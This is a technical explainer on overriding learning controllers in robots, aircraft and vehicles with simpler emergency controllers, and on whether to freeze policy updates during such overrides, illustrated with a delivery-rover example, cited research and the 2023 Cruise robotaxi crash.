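# Overriding a Learning Policy in an Emergency and Freezing Its Updates

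## What is overridden, what is frozen, and the choices between them

A warehouse robot, an aircraft or a delivery vehicle may carry a trained policy, a function that turns sensor readings into actions, and a learning algorithm may keep adjusting that policy from experience while the machine is in use. Because the policy can make dangerous mistakes, engineers often install a simpler controller that takes over when danger is near. The designer must then decide whether the policy should keep learning while the simpler controller is driving. Stopping the learning is right for some learning rules but not others, and it has drawbacks of its own. Designers often stop it because the incoming data now reflect another controller's behaviour.

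### One time step of a delivery rover

One example is a small rover that carries parcels along a pavement and acts ten times a second. At the start of one step, the rover is moving at 2 metres per second and a pedestrian is standing 1.2 metres ahead. Its sensors report this as the *state*. The *task policy*, the trained system that normally chooses the actions, maps this state to a *proposed action*, such as accelerating at 1 metre per second squared.

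The proposal goes to a *monitor* before it reaches the motors. The monitor selects either the task policy or an *emergency controller*, which is designed only to reach or keep a safe state. On this rover, the emergency controller only brakes, at 2 metres per second squared. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) also uses a braking controller as its example. A rover at speed $v$ with maximum deceleration $a_{max}$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a_{max})$ to stop, and braking protects it as long as that distance is shorter than the gap to the nearest obstacle.

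Our rover needs 1 metre to stop and has 1.2 metres. If it accelerated for a tenth of a second, it would be moving at 2.1 metres per second and would need 1.1 metres to stop, with slightly less than 1 metre left. That state is outside the *recoverable region*, the states from which the emergency controller can still keep the system safe. The monitor therefore begins an *override*, and the *executed action* is full braking.

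The rover also has a learner, the software that changes the task policy. The learner then receives a record of the step and may make an *update*, meaning any change to the task policy that comes from experience. Updates include new network weights, revised value estimates, changes to the running averages that scale the sensor inputs, and new entries in a stored memory. This step had two actions, accelerate and brake, instead of the usual one, so the designer must choose which to include in the record, or whether the learner should update at all. A *freeze* halts updates while the system keeps running.

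### The reinforcement learning behind an update

In reinforcement learning the designer scores each step with a number, the *reward*. The rover might earn 1 for every step of progress and lose 100 for a collision. The learner looks for a policy with a high *return*, the sum of future rewards in which later ones count for less:

$$R_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0.9, a reward counts about a third as much if it comes ten steps later, and an endless run of rewards of 1 adds up to 10.

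The *action value* $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy from then on. Nobody knows these values in advance, so many systems train a *critic*, a network that estimates them. After each step the learner moves the estimate for the action in the record a little way towards a target,

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward that came in, $s'$ the next state and $a'$ an action in that state. Much of the trouble with overrides comes down to what goes in the place of $a'$.

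*On-policy* learning computes its target from the action the system actually took next, so it learns the value of the behaviour it is following. *Off-policy* learning uses the action another policy would have taken, usually the best policy known so far, so it learns the value of a different behaviour from the same data. Suppose the rover earns a reward of 1 and then brakes as a random experiment. The critic's current estimates for the next state are 8 for driving on and 2 for braking. The on-policy target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, and the off-policy target is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. Both are valid, but the first is the value of driving with the experiments included and the second is the value without them. The same arithmetic determines what the policy learns when the braking is an emergency override instead of an experiment.

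*Policy-gradient* methods adjust the policy's weights $\theta$ directly. In the simplest version, the learner observes the return $G$ that followed an action, then shifts the weights along $G\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)$, where $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ is the probability the policy gave to that action. Over many steps, actions with better returns become more probable. This formula assumes that the policy itself drew the action. Actor-critic methods combine the two ideas by using the policy as the actor and replacing the observed return with the critic's estimate.

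Many off-policy systems also keep a *replay buffer*, a store of past records from which the learner draws random batches. An update made at noon may use records from the morning, so keeping new records out of the buffer is different from stopping the updates.

### Control and learning are separate settings

Phan and colleagues write their design as two equations. One gives the executed action, which comes from the task policy while that policy is in control and from the emergency controller otherwise. The other gives the policy's weights, which stay the same in one condition and are updated by a learning step in the other. A designer can change either equation without changing the other, which allows four combinations.

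NASA's NF-15B, an extensively modified F-15, used a neural network to adapt its flight control while in the air. Bosworth writes in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that the purpose was to make the airplane more survivable after a failure or damage that changes how it flies. The learning algorithm ran on a separate processor with adjustable learning rates and limits on its weights. The control laws ran on a quadruple-redundant system, and a limiter restrained the adaptation signals, according to Bosworth's presentation on the same aircraft. This case counts against a rule that danger must always stop learning, because a freeze at the first sign of damage would have switched off the adaptation just when the aircraft needed it.

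A policy can also act with fixed weights. In *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, a master's thesis from Gothenburg, Chen and Nan (2026) permanently freeze the task policy. Their method is meant for policies from a third party or an old system, whose parameters the safety engineer cannot access. A learned critic estimates the collision risk of each proposed action. Low-risk actions go through, moderately risky ones get a small correction, and a network called the Recovery Actor takes over when the risk is high and an obstacle is very close. In 100 simulated episodes of a robot arm reaching past an obstacle, the share with a collision fell from 0.70 to zero, and the episodes took 11% more steps. The reduction was smaller in the mazes, where the collision rate fell from 0.587 to 0.290 in the medium one and from 0.653 to 0.413 in the large one.

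A policy with permanently fixed weights has no updates to freeze during an override, although if it has a growing memory, that memory still changes. In the thesis, only the task policy is frozen. The critic and the Recovery Actor keep learning from the runs in which they intervene, so the safety components are still changing. Neither is an emergency controller in the strict sense of something simple that engineers have checked separately. The collisions that remained in the mazes are one reason this difference matters.

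Phan and colleagues' main design keeps learning on during the override. This reverses the intuitive rule, since the weights change only while the emergency controller is in control and stay constant while the policy is. During the override the policy runs in *shadow mode*, where it keeps proposing actions that the system does not execute. A simulator computes the state each proposed action would have led to one step later, and the learner trains on the result. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) presents a later design with the same parts. It offers this method and an alternative in which the record contains the emergency controller's action. Both designs use an off-policy learner, which can in principle learn from data generated by a controller other than the policy.

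The nearest example of an override with learning frozen is a scheme that Phan and colleagues use for initial training. When the policy proposes an action that would leave the recoverable region, the learner gets one record of the proposal, with a penalty attached. The emergency controller then brings the run to a safe end, and none of its actions train the policy. This scheme withholds data, whereas a complete freeze would also stop the learner from training on old records in the meantime. On an inverted pendulum, policies trained this way did better than policies trained on the emergency controller's substituted actions. But the better policies had also received the penalties, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from leaving out the recovery actions.

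### Pausing the learning does not stop the system

Pausing learning protects the policy from further change but does not correct its current behavior. Suppose that after some weeks of updates the rover has begun to pass pedestrians too closely. If an operator switches off the learner, the weights stay the same, so the rover keeps passing too closely and can no longer learn to do better.

An override alone has the opposite problem. The rover brakes, but if the learner is still running, the policy keeps changing while it has no control over the wheels. The policy that gets control back is then a changed one that nobody has tested. The override has to come within a fraction of a second, whereas the freeze matters for what the policy does after *hand-back*, the return of control to it.

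One switch may not both override the policy and freeze its updates. The learner may run on its own processor, as on the NF-15B, or on a server that collects data from a whole fleet, so a stop button on the vehicle does not necessarily stop it.

A third measure is to shut the whole system down, but this suits only machines that can do without a controller for a while, such as a rover at rest on a pavement. In an aircraft in flight, the override has to put something else in charge. A shutdown also doesn't undo the updates that made the policy dangerous, so the rover restarts with the same weights.

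### Where the override and the freeze come from

The override comes from work on software upgrades. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes the Simplex architecture, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed so that factories and defence systems could replace control software without stopping. The paper cites a plant that never installed a proven process improvement, partly because the last change to the control code had taken the whole process down.

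Under Simplex, a new component first runs in what is also called shadow mode: it receives live inputs and computes outputs, which the system monitors but does not use. Once the outputs have settled, the system switches off the old component and switches on the new one. Where a fault could cause physical damage, a trusted safety unit with its own controller stands by. In one demonstration, the institute let audience members insert arbitrary bugs into software that was balancing an inverted pendulum, and the bugs could not make the control worse.

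Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, called the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and gave the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex software written for that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary controller can stabilise.

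This arrangement still appears in recent work. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied it to neural controllers for a rover and a pendulum, with a monitor that switches to the safe controller and back. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose it as the runtime layer in a research agenda for vehicles and drones that use large pretrained models.

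The original Simplex needed no rule about learning because its components changed only when someone replaced them, in a supervised procedure that could be reversed. Phan and colleagues point out that in the traditional version, the emergency controller also kept control permanently once it took over. A policy that changes many times an hour and is meant to regain control fits neither assumption.

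The freeze has its roots in adaptive control, the branch of engineering that deals with controllers that tune their own parameters during operation. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace it to the 1950s, when high-performance aircraft met too wide a range of flying conditions for fixed settings. An early method, the MIT rule, was

$$\dot{\theta} = -k\,e\,\nabla_\theta e.$$

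Here $e$ is the difference between the aircraft's actual behavior and the reference behavior, $\theta$ stands for the controller's parameters, and $k$ sets the speed of adjustment. The rule changes the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. It contains no term for the cause of the error, so a gust of wind changes the parameters as readily as a bad setting does. The MIT rule could make a system unstable. Its successors had stability proofs but were still inadequate against disturbances that the proofs left out. Engineers responded with a series of modifications starting around 1979.

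One of these modifications is the *dead zone*, which sets the update to zero while the error is no larger than the known noise (Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues, 2019, *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*). The method is still in use. *Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation* (2023) describes an autopilot that uses a dead zone to suppress the effect of small errors on its settings. A dead zone would be little help in an emergency, though, because errors are then usually large.

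Hägglund and Åström (2000) describe a closer precedent for the freeze in *Supervision of adaptive control algorithms*. They report that industrial adaptive controllers have supervisory functions that allow adaptation only when the signals vary enough to be informative. They propose further functions that prevent adaptation during the first phase of the response to a load disturbance and while a signal is saturated. Saturation typically means that the controller's command exceeds what the actuator can deliver, so the executed action differs from the proposed one, as it does in an override.

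*Adaptive control system having hedge unit and related apparatus and methods*, a patent by Johnson and Calise filed in 2000, already offered an alternative to suspending adaptation. It leaves the adaptation running and corrects the error signal instead. The system predicts the machine's motion twice, once with an unwanted effect and once without it, and uses the difference to remove that effect from the error before the error reaches the learning rule. The patent lists actuator limits and control by an operator among these effects. The accuracy of the model that makes the two predictions limits how well the correction works.

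## Building the emergency controller and setting when it takes over

An emergency controller helps only if it takes over early enough. A rover moving at full speed will hit a wall if it starts braking 10 centimetres away, even with perfect brakes. The designer has to work out which states the controller can handle, and the monitor has to switch to it before the machine leaves those states.

### The recoverable region

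Phan and colleagues define the recoverable region from a set $U$ of unsafe states, such as those in which a rover touches an obstacle, and the emergency controller's rule $\beta$, which gives an action for every state. Let $f(s,a)$ be the state that follows when the system takes action $a$ in state $s$. The recoverable region $R$ is the largest set of states with two properties:

$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s)) \in R, \qquad R \cap U = \varnothing.$$

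Every state in the region $R$ is safe, and the emergency controller never steers the system out of $R$. Starting from any state in $R$, the controller therefore keeps the system safe indefinitely. The monitor must take over whenever the proposed action $a$ would lead outside $R$ ($f(s,a) \notin R$).

There is usually a band of states between the recoverable region and the unsafe states where nothing has gone wrong yet, but the emergency controller can no longer keep the system from becoming unsafe. A monitor that waits for visible harm, or even for a near miss, switches to the emergency controller too late, after the system has entered this band.

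The band is wide in an artificial pancreas, another of Phan and colleagues' test systems. The device doses insulin to keep a patient's blood glucose between 4 and 11 millimoles per litre. It cannot remove insulin from the body, so the emergency controller can only switch the pump off. A patient with a normal reading of 7 may already have received enough insulin to bring the reading below 4 even with the pump off. The monitor therefore has to hand control to the emergency controller while the reading is still normal, and it finds such states by simulating the patient with no further insulin.

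For a braking rover, one formula gives the region, but most machines need more work. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) discusses the problem for a parcel robot on a pavement two metres wide. Jäger and colleagues start with the states from which the fallback controller is sure to bring the robot back to its path. An engineer can find such states with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls as the system settles, like the energy of a ball rolling to rest at the bottom of a bowl. These functions are hard to find and tend to give a region smaller than the true one. Reachability analysis instead computes where the robot can go from each starting state. Jäger and colleagues then remove every state more than 1 metre from the path. Because a robot could start within that limit and swing past it on the way back, they also require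 the fallback controller to keep the robot inside the remaining set.

Another option is to test states as they come up. In model predictive shielding, the monitor predicts the state the proposed action would lead to and simulates the emergency controller from there for a fixed number of steps. It accepts the action only if the simulated machine reaches a safe resting condition. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) builds on this method. Testing states this way avoids mapping the whole region in advance, but the guarantee depends on how accurate the simulator is.

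### The rover's takeover distance

Phan and colleagues' simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and brakes at up to 1.6 metres per second squared. At top speed it needs $0.8^2/(2 \times 1.6) = 0.2$ metres to stop. The designers add a safety gap of 0.2 metres, which the rover must keep from any obstacle. They add another 0.01 metres because part of an obstacle can stick out between the lines of sight of two neighbouring distance sensors. The edge of the recoverable region at top speed is therefore

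$$0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.41 \text{ metres.}$$

At half the speed the braking distance drops to a quarter, 0.05 metres, and the edge moves in to 0.26 metres.

Now suppose that a delay $\tau$ passes between the moment the rover crosses the edge and the moment the brakes engage. The rover covers $v\tau$ in the meantime, so the monitor needs a takeover distance of

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a_{max}} + 0.21.$$

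With a quarter-second delay, the emergency controller has to take over 0.61 metres from the obstacle when the rover is at top speed. If the designer had left the takeover distance at 0.41 metres, the rover would roll 0.2 metres before braking and another 0.2 while braking, using up the whole safety gap and stopping 1 centimetre from the obstacle. With a half-second delay and the same 0.41-metre takeover distance, it would hit the obstacle at almost full speed.

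This formula assumes constant speed during the delay, so it gives too short a distance for a rover below its top speed, which the task policy may accelerate. At 0.4 metres per second with a quarter-second delay, the formula gives 0.36 metres. But full acceleration would bring the rover to 0.8 metres per second in that time, over a distance of 0.15 metres, and it would then need 0.2 metres to stop. The safe distance is 0.56 metres, 20 centimetres more than the formula gives.

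All these figures are also based on stationary obstacles, like those in the simulation. The rover takes half a second to stop from top speed, and a person walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second covers 0.7 metres in that time.

### Checking a proposed action

Phan and colleagues list three ways to decide whether an action leads out of the region.

The designer can shrink the region by moving its boundary inwards by the furthest the state can travel in one time step. The monitor then takes over whenever the current state is outside the smaller region, whatever action the task policy proposes. The rover acts every tenth of a second and covers 0.08 metres per step at top speed, so its boundary moves from 0.41 to 0.49 metres. This check needs almost no computation, but it overrides the task policy even when that policy is already braking hard.

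*One-step simulation.* The monitor uses a model of the machine to simulate the proposed action for one step, then checks the resulting state. The rover uses this check. When it has 0.45 metres to go at top speed, holding that speed would leave 0.37 metres, so the monitor overrides that proposal but allows one to brake fully. The method suits machines whose next state is predictable.

When wind, slippery ground or sensor error makes the next state uncertain, the monitor computes the reachable set, which is all the states the machine could be in one step later. It takes over if any of them lies outside the region. This covers uncertainty that a single simulated step leaves out, but it takes more computation and causes more unnecessary overrides, since the worst case rarely happens.

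### Replacing, correcting or blending the action

Once the monitor has rejected a proposal, the system can replace it with the emergency controller's action, correct it to the nearest safe action, or blend the two. Take the rover at top speed with 0.45 metres to go and a proposal to hold its speed. Replacement gives full braking at 1.6 metres per second squared. The nearest safe action is the solution of

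$$\min_{a}\; \lVert a - a_{task} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(s,a) \in R,$$

which here means braking at about 0.76 metres per second squared. That is less than half as hard, and it puts the rover exactly on the edge of the region. Any error in the model of the brakes could push it over. Phan and colleagues chose replacement, and they point out that one well-known correction method has no formal guarantee because it learns its safety constraint from data.

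Blending executes a weighted average of the task policy's action and the emergency controller's. With equal weights, the rover brakes at 0.8 metres per second squared, which is just enough. With a quarter of the weight on the emergency controller, it brakes at 0.4, which is too little. A weighted average isn't guaranteed to be safe, so the monitor has to check the blended action too. Blending is worse for steering, because if the task policy would pass a post on the left and the emergency controller would pass it on the right, the average steers the rover into the post.

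Replacement is the easiest to verify, because the emergency controller's action needs no further calculation. It is also the most disruptive, both for the task and for a policy that learns from the resulting data. A controller that only brakes can leave a robot standing in front of an obstacle it could have driven around. Banerjee and colleagues reduce this disruption with a planner that looks a few steps ahead and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Every state along the plan must be one from which the simple emergency controller could still recover, and if the planner finds no such plan, the emergency controller acts. Across 13 simulated tasks, the trained policies triggered the safety mechanism 76% less often than with ordinary model predictive shielding and earned 29% higher returns. The planner estimates long-term reward with the task policy's own value estimates. A bad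 estimate can make the plan inefficient but not unsafe, because the recoverability check does not use it. Computation grows exponentially with the number of steps planned, which limits the method on a small onboard computer.

### The price of a false alarm and of a miss

A monitor must take over early enough to prevent accidents, but not so readily that the machine becomes useless. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) assigns a penalty to each error. In the paper, a simulated six-rotor drone must stay inside a box of permitted airspace around its route. The emergency controller cuts the rotors and opens a parachute, which ends the flight. The penalty is 1 for leaving the box, $\alpha$ for opening the parachute, and 0 for flying on safely.

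If the parachute always works and the monitor has only one chance to decide, it should open the parachute when the probability $p$ of leaving the box exceeds $\alpha$, because $p$ is the expected penalty for waiting. At $\alpha = 0.1$ this rule allows up to ten parachute landings to prevent one exit from the box, and at $\alpha = 1$ the monitor never opens the parachute. In practice the monitor decides at every step, and waiting may reveal that the wind is dropping, so Lazarus and colleagues trained the monitor by reinforcement learning.

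They compared the learned monitor with a shrunken region, which meant opening the parachute whenever the drone came within a fixed distance of the boundary. Random winds carried the unprotected drone out of the box in about a quarter of flights. Over a range of penalties and distances, the learned monitor gave a better trade-off between parachute openings and escapes. It used speed and wind as well as distance, so it could distinguish a drone flying along the boundary from one flying towards it. A fixed distance is a weak baseline because it can't make that distinction, and the comparison covers only one simple route in a simulator.

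Early in training, the monitor opened the parachute in every flight. Reinforcement learning needs to try random actions, and a flight has hundreds or thousands of steps, so one of these actions almost always opened the parachute before the drone could finish, and the training rarely included a completed mission. Lazarus and colleagues solved this by starting the monitor's training on flights recorded with the fixed-distance rule. They also limited the monitor to a weighted sum of a few measurements, because a deep network would have been as hard to verify as the autopilot it was meant to guard.

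The penalty $\alpha$ depends on the emergency action. Braking for a tenth of a second on an empty pavement does almost no harm, so a rover can tolerate many false alarms. On a busy road, the same action can hurt someone. In 2024 the robotaxi company Cruise recalled its driving software because of unexpected braking. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067*, filed with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, identifies the danger as a rear-end collision with a vehicle following closely. The recall covered 1,194 units, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024).

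### When no prepared response fits

The methods so far require the designer to foresee the danger and build a controller for it. Maguire, Ketz and colleagues (2021) tried to remove this requirement in *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations*. They trained a network to compress and reconstruct camera images from a simulated car on empty roads. The network reconstructs unfamiliar scenes less accurately, so its reconstruction error measures novelty. When recent errors indicate a sustained rise above a threshold, an emergency module takes over for 30 time steps. It tries actions, observes how fast the error rises after each, and quickly settles on those that slow the rise.

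In nine scenes with a stationary obstacle, such as a parked car or a vending machine, the method avoided a collision in 71% of runs at 20 kilometres per hour. Random actions succeeded in 24%, and doing nothing always failed. The method detected the danger about 8 metres from the obstacle on average, which was sometimes too late for the manoeuvre. At 30 kilometres per hour, the method succeeded in 69% of runs and random actions in 25%, but the researchers started the response by hand, so this test did not measure whether the method could detect danger in time.

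Eight metres is more than enough for ordinary brakes, since a car travelling at 20 kilometres per hour and braking at 4 metres per second squared stops in under 4 metres. The experiment did not compare the improvised response with a plain braking controller, which would probably have done better in these scenes. Maguire and colleagues were not trying to build the best obstacle avoidance, and their method is most interesting where no standard action such as braking exists.

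The method's main weakness is that it assumes a familiar view is safe. In some runs, the error dropped sharply because the car had turned and the obstacle was out of view. The car had also avoided the obstacle in those runs, but a danger can leave the camera's view without going away, and the method would treat that as success. Novelty is therefore better used to start a simple, prepared response early than to decide what that response should be.

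### When the response does the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi struck her, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. An analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise commissioned and filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024), reconstructs both the late braking and the pull-over.

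The taxi could have avoided the pedestrian entirely by starting to brake just as she landed in its lane, 0.78 seconds before contact, but no later. It sent the braking command 0.25 seconds before contact. At roughly 30 kilometres per hour, the delay used up about 4.4 of the 6.55 metres available. The taxi's cameras also had a full view of the other car hitting her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, but the software did not account for a collision between the two. Exponent suggests that the taxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to that first collision. This is hard to reconcile with the firm's own braking figure, since the first collision came about two seconds before the taxi had to start braking.

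Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software chose between staying put and pulling over based on who was involved, how severe the impact seemed, and which side of the car was hit. The collision detector relied on the object tracker to determine the side. Just before impact, the pedestrian was so low and close that the laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The detector therefore classified a frontal collision as a side impact, and the software selected a pull-over instead of an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where a pull-over should end, but a map error kept the software from recognizing this.

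Cruise's engineers had designed the pull-over to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop after something has gone wrong. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, objects that such a stop is not necessarily the least risky option, and argues that the car should not have moved without approval from the remote staff. They connected within five seconds, but by then the car was already dragging the pedestrian. Cruise had reason to avoid leaving the car where it was, because stalled robotaxis had blocked traffic before and the company had been heavily criticized for it. A stationary car can also be in danger, for instance on a railway crossing. But waiting a few seconds would have done little harm here.

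The definition of the recoverable region assumes that the state $s$ is known, but after the impact several states fit the taxi's sensor readings. In that situation, an action is acceptable only if it is safe in all of the possible states. In one of them a person was under the car, so driving on was a mistake. Zheng and colleagues recommend that perception components report "unknown" or a degraded status when their assumptions fail, instead of passing on a doubtful guess as fact. A collision detector built that way could have reported an impact at an unknown location, for which the sensible response is to stay still.

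Cruise recalled 950 units and changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in this collision. The company estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving would rarely reveal a fault that infrequent, so designers have to test emergency responses in situations they create on purpose.

### What must be independent of the task policy

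The taxi's collision response was part of the same driving software that had failed to foresee the collision, and it inherited a bad object track. A much cruder check finally stopped the car. The pedestrian's body held back one of the wheels, the mismatch between the wheel speeds grew, and the software entered a degraded state that brought the car to a halt. Koopman notes that the pull-over could otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. The wheel sensors could not detect that a person was there, but they did not depend on the tracker.

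**Sensors.** The monitor needs at least one input that bypasses the task policy's perception. A rover's monitor, for example, can read the distance sensors directly. It should not read inputs that the task policy has rescaled with its running averages, because an update to those averages would shift the takeover distance even if nobody changed the threshold.

If the learning policy and the emergency controller share a map, tracker or simulator, its errors affect both. The emergency controller and the monitor should be small enough for engineers to check separately. If sharing a component is unavoidable, its failure must lead to a safe action by default.

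**Computing hardware.** A task policy that crashes or uses all the processor time must not be able to stop the monitor. If the monitor runs on separate hardware, it can treat a late proposal as rejected and hand control to the emergency controller.

The learner must have no write access to the emergency controller, the monitor's thresholds or the model that defines the recoverable region. Engineers may use learning to build a monitor, as Lazarus and colleagues did, but they should freeze its weights and check the frozen version before using it. If the monitor kept learning from the same experience as the task policy, both could learn to treat the same dangerous state as normal.

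The two controllers cannot be completely separate because they use the same brakes and wheels. Even on its own computer, an emergency controller that assumes braking of 1.6 metres per second squared will overestimate how quickly the rover can stop on ice. The takeover distance should therefore be based on the braking rate on the worst surface the rover may drive on.

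## Errors that enter the policy when updates continue during an override

While the emergency controller is driving, the rover keeps producing data, and the learner can process it like any other data. The resulting errors depend on the learning rule and on which of a step's two actions the record contains.

### Crediting the proposal with the braking

Suppose the record stores the action the policy proposed. The rover is again moving at 2 metres per second, 1.2 metres from a pedestrian, and the policy proposes to accelerate. The emergency controller brakes instead. The rover rolls a little further, which earns a reward of 1, and nobody gets hurt. If the critic values the next state at 5, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the learner assigns that value to accelerating.

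Without the override, a rover that kept accelerating would hit the pedestrian on the sixth step. Five rewards of 1 followed by a loss of 100 give a return of about −55. The critic instead estimates 5.5 because it credits the acceleration with the result of the braking. A policy-gradient learner makes the same mistake more directly, by raising the probability of accelerating when a good return follows. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends training the critic on the executed action.

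The figure of 5.5 is still correct for one purpose. It is the value of *proposing* to accelerate on a rover whose emergency controller always takes over. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) makes this precise. If $\phi(s,a)$ is the action that the system executes when the policy proposes $a$, the policy is learning in a modified world with

$$P_\phi(s'|s,a) = P(s'|s,\phi(s,a)), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r(s,\phi(s,a)).$$

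If the override is treated as part of the environment, unsafe proposals lead to safe actions and the learning problem is well posed. But the learned values become wrong if someone later removes the override, changes the takeover distance, or copies the weights to a vehicle without a monitor.

A long override causes a further difficulty because the function $\phi$ depends only on the current state and proposal, but the rover's emergency controller stays in charge until hand-back. The same proposal in the same state may therefore reach the wheels on one occasion and have no effect on another. To learn consistent values, the learner needs an input that shows which controller is in charge.

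### Braking fifty times too often

If the record contains the executed action, it is accurate, but the policy-gradient formula wrongly assumes that the policy chose that action.

In a given state, a policy might brake with probability 0.02 and drive on with probability 0.98. If the alarm is false, driving on would bring a return of 8, while braking brings 6. Under the policy's own control, about 2 in 100 records from this state would show braking. During the override all 100 do, which is 50 times as many.

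The usual correction is *importance sampling*, which gives each record a weight. Let $\pi(a|s)$ be the probability of an action under the policy, $\mu(a|s)$ its probability under the controller in charge, and $g(a)$ the update that a record of that action produces. The learner needs the average $\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,g(a)$, but the data supply $\sum_a \mu(a|s)\,g(a)$. A weight $w(a)$ repairs this if $\mu(a|s)\,w(a) = \pi(a|s)$, so

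$$w(a) = \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}, \qquad w(\text{brake}) = \frac{0.02}{1} = 0.02.$$

The weight fixes the frequency of braking, but it can't create records of driving on. Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, the log-odds of braking. Then $\nabla \log \pi$ is 0.98 for braking and −0.02 for driving on. With the policy in control, the average update would be

$$0.02 \times 0.98 \times 6 \;-\; 0.98 \times 0.02 \times 8 = -0.039,$$

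which correctly makes braking less likely. During the override, the unweighted update is 0.98 × 6 = 5.88, a large push towards braking. The weight cuts this to 0.118, which is 50 times smaller but still has the wrong sign, because the second term is missing.

Actor-critic methods do better because they first subtract an estimate of the state's average return. With the correct average of 7.96, the weighted update becomes 0.02 × 0.98 × (6 − 7.96) = −0.038, which is almost exactly right. However, that average depends on the return of 8 from driving on, which the critic can learn only when the rover drives on. If the monitor brakes every time the rover reaches this state, the critic's estimate drifts towards 6 and the update shrinks to zero.

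A method that corrects a whole sequence of actions also multiplies the weights of the individual steps. Five override steps with a weight of 0.02 each give a product of about 3 in a billion, so the sequence has practically no influence on the policy.

The weight of 0.02 is defined only because this example has two separate actions. Most robots choose from a continuous range of actions, and their policies assign a probability density to each braking force. Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeExplorer* that a deterministic recovery controller has no density, so the ratio is undefined for the actions that require it.

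Their solution is to leave the recovery controller's actions out of the gradient while keeping the rewards. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the states in which the policy is in control, and $r(\tau)$ the return of a whole run $\tau$. Then the gradient of the return that policy and recovery controller earn together is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_t \mathbb{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{M}]\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\right) r(\tau)\right].$$

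The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the policy is in control and 0 otherwise. The recovery steps drop out because the recovery controller's behaviour doesn't depend on the weights $\theta$, so its derivative is zero. This amounts to freezing updates only for the recovery controller's choices, so a penalty during the recovery still counts against the earlier actions that led to it.

Daneshmand and colleagues tested the method on three simulated walking and running robots. On the four-legged Ant, where 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, the full method reached the target reward in all ten training runs, while a version without masking reached it in two. This comparison is better evidence for masking than the headline result of 21 to 255 times fewer falls than standard training, because the recovery controller also contributed to that reduction. Importance sampling performed poorly, with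 gradient variance up to 13 orders of magnitude higher, and a version with capped weights lost 40% of the reward on Ant.

The proof assumes that the takeover depends only on the state. If a monitor checks each proposed action, as the rover's does, the takeover also depends on the policy's weights, so the simple formula no longer applies to that step. The formula also optimises the policy and the recovery controller as a pair, so the resulting policy may perform poorly without the controller, although this gap shrinks as the policy controls more of the states.

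### Many proposals, one result

When the rover is 1.2 metres from the pedestrian, the monitor rejects proposed accelerations of both 0.2 and 1 metre per second squared. The emergency controller brakes fully in both cases, so the next state and the reward are the same. If the record contains the proposed acceleration, the critic learns the same value for both.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. Aliasing matters because many actor-critic methods improve the policy by following the slope of the critic, $\nabla_a Q(s,a)$, towards better actions. The slope is zero across the rejected proposals, so the policy gets no indication that 0.2 is closer to an acceptable action than 1, and it may keep proposing either.

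Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways of training systems that correct each unsafe proposal to the nearest safe action. In one, the learner treats the correction as part of the environment, and the critic has to learn its effect from data. In the other, the correction is the last layer of the policy, and the learner calculates the gradient through it. Aliasing did more harm in the second, where some components of the gradient are exactly zero instead of shrinking gradually as the critic learns.

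A common remedy is a penalty proportional to the size of the correction. At 2 per unit, the penalty is 4.4 for replacing an acceleration of 0.2 with braking at 2, and 6 for replacing an acceleration of 1 with the same braking. The critic now has a slope that leads towards smaller accelerations. With remedies of this kind, the second arrangement matched or outperformed the first in a range of the test environments. But a penalty also changes the policy's objective, since avoiding corrections becomes a goal in itself.

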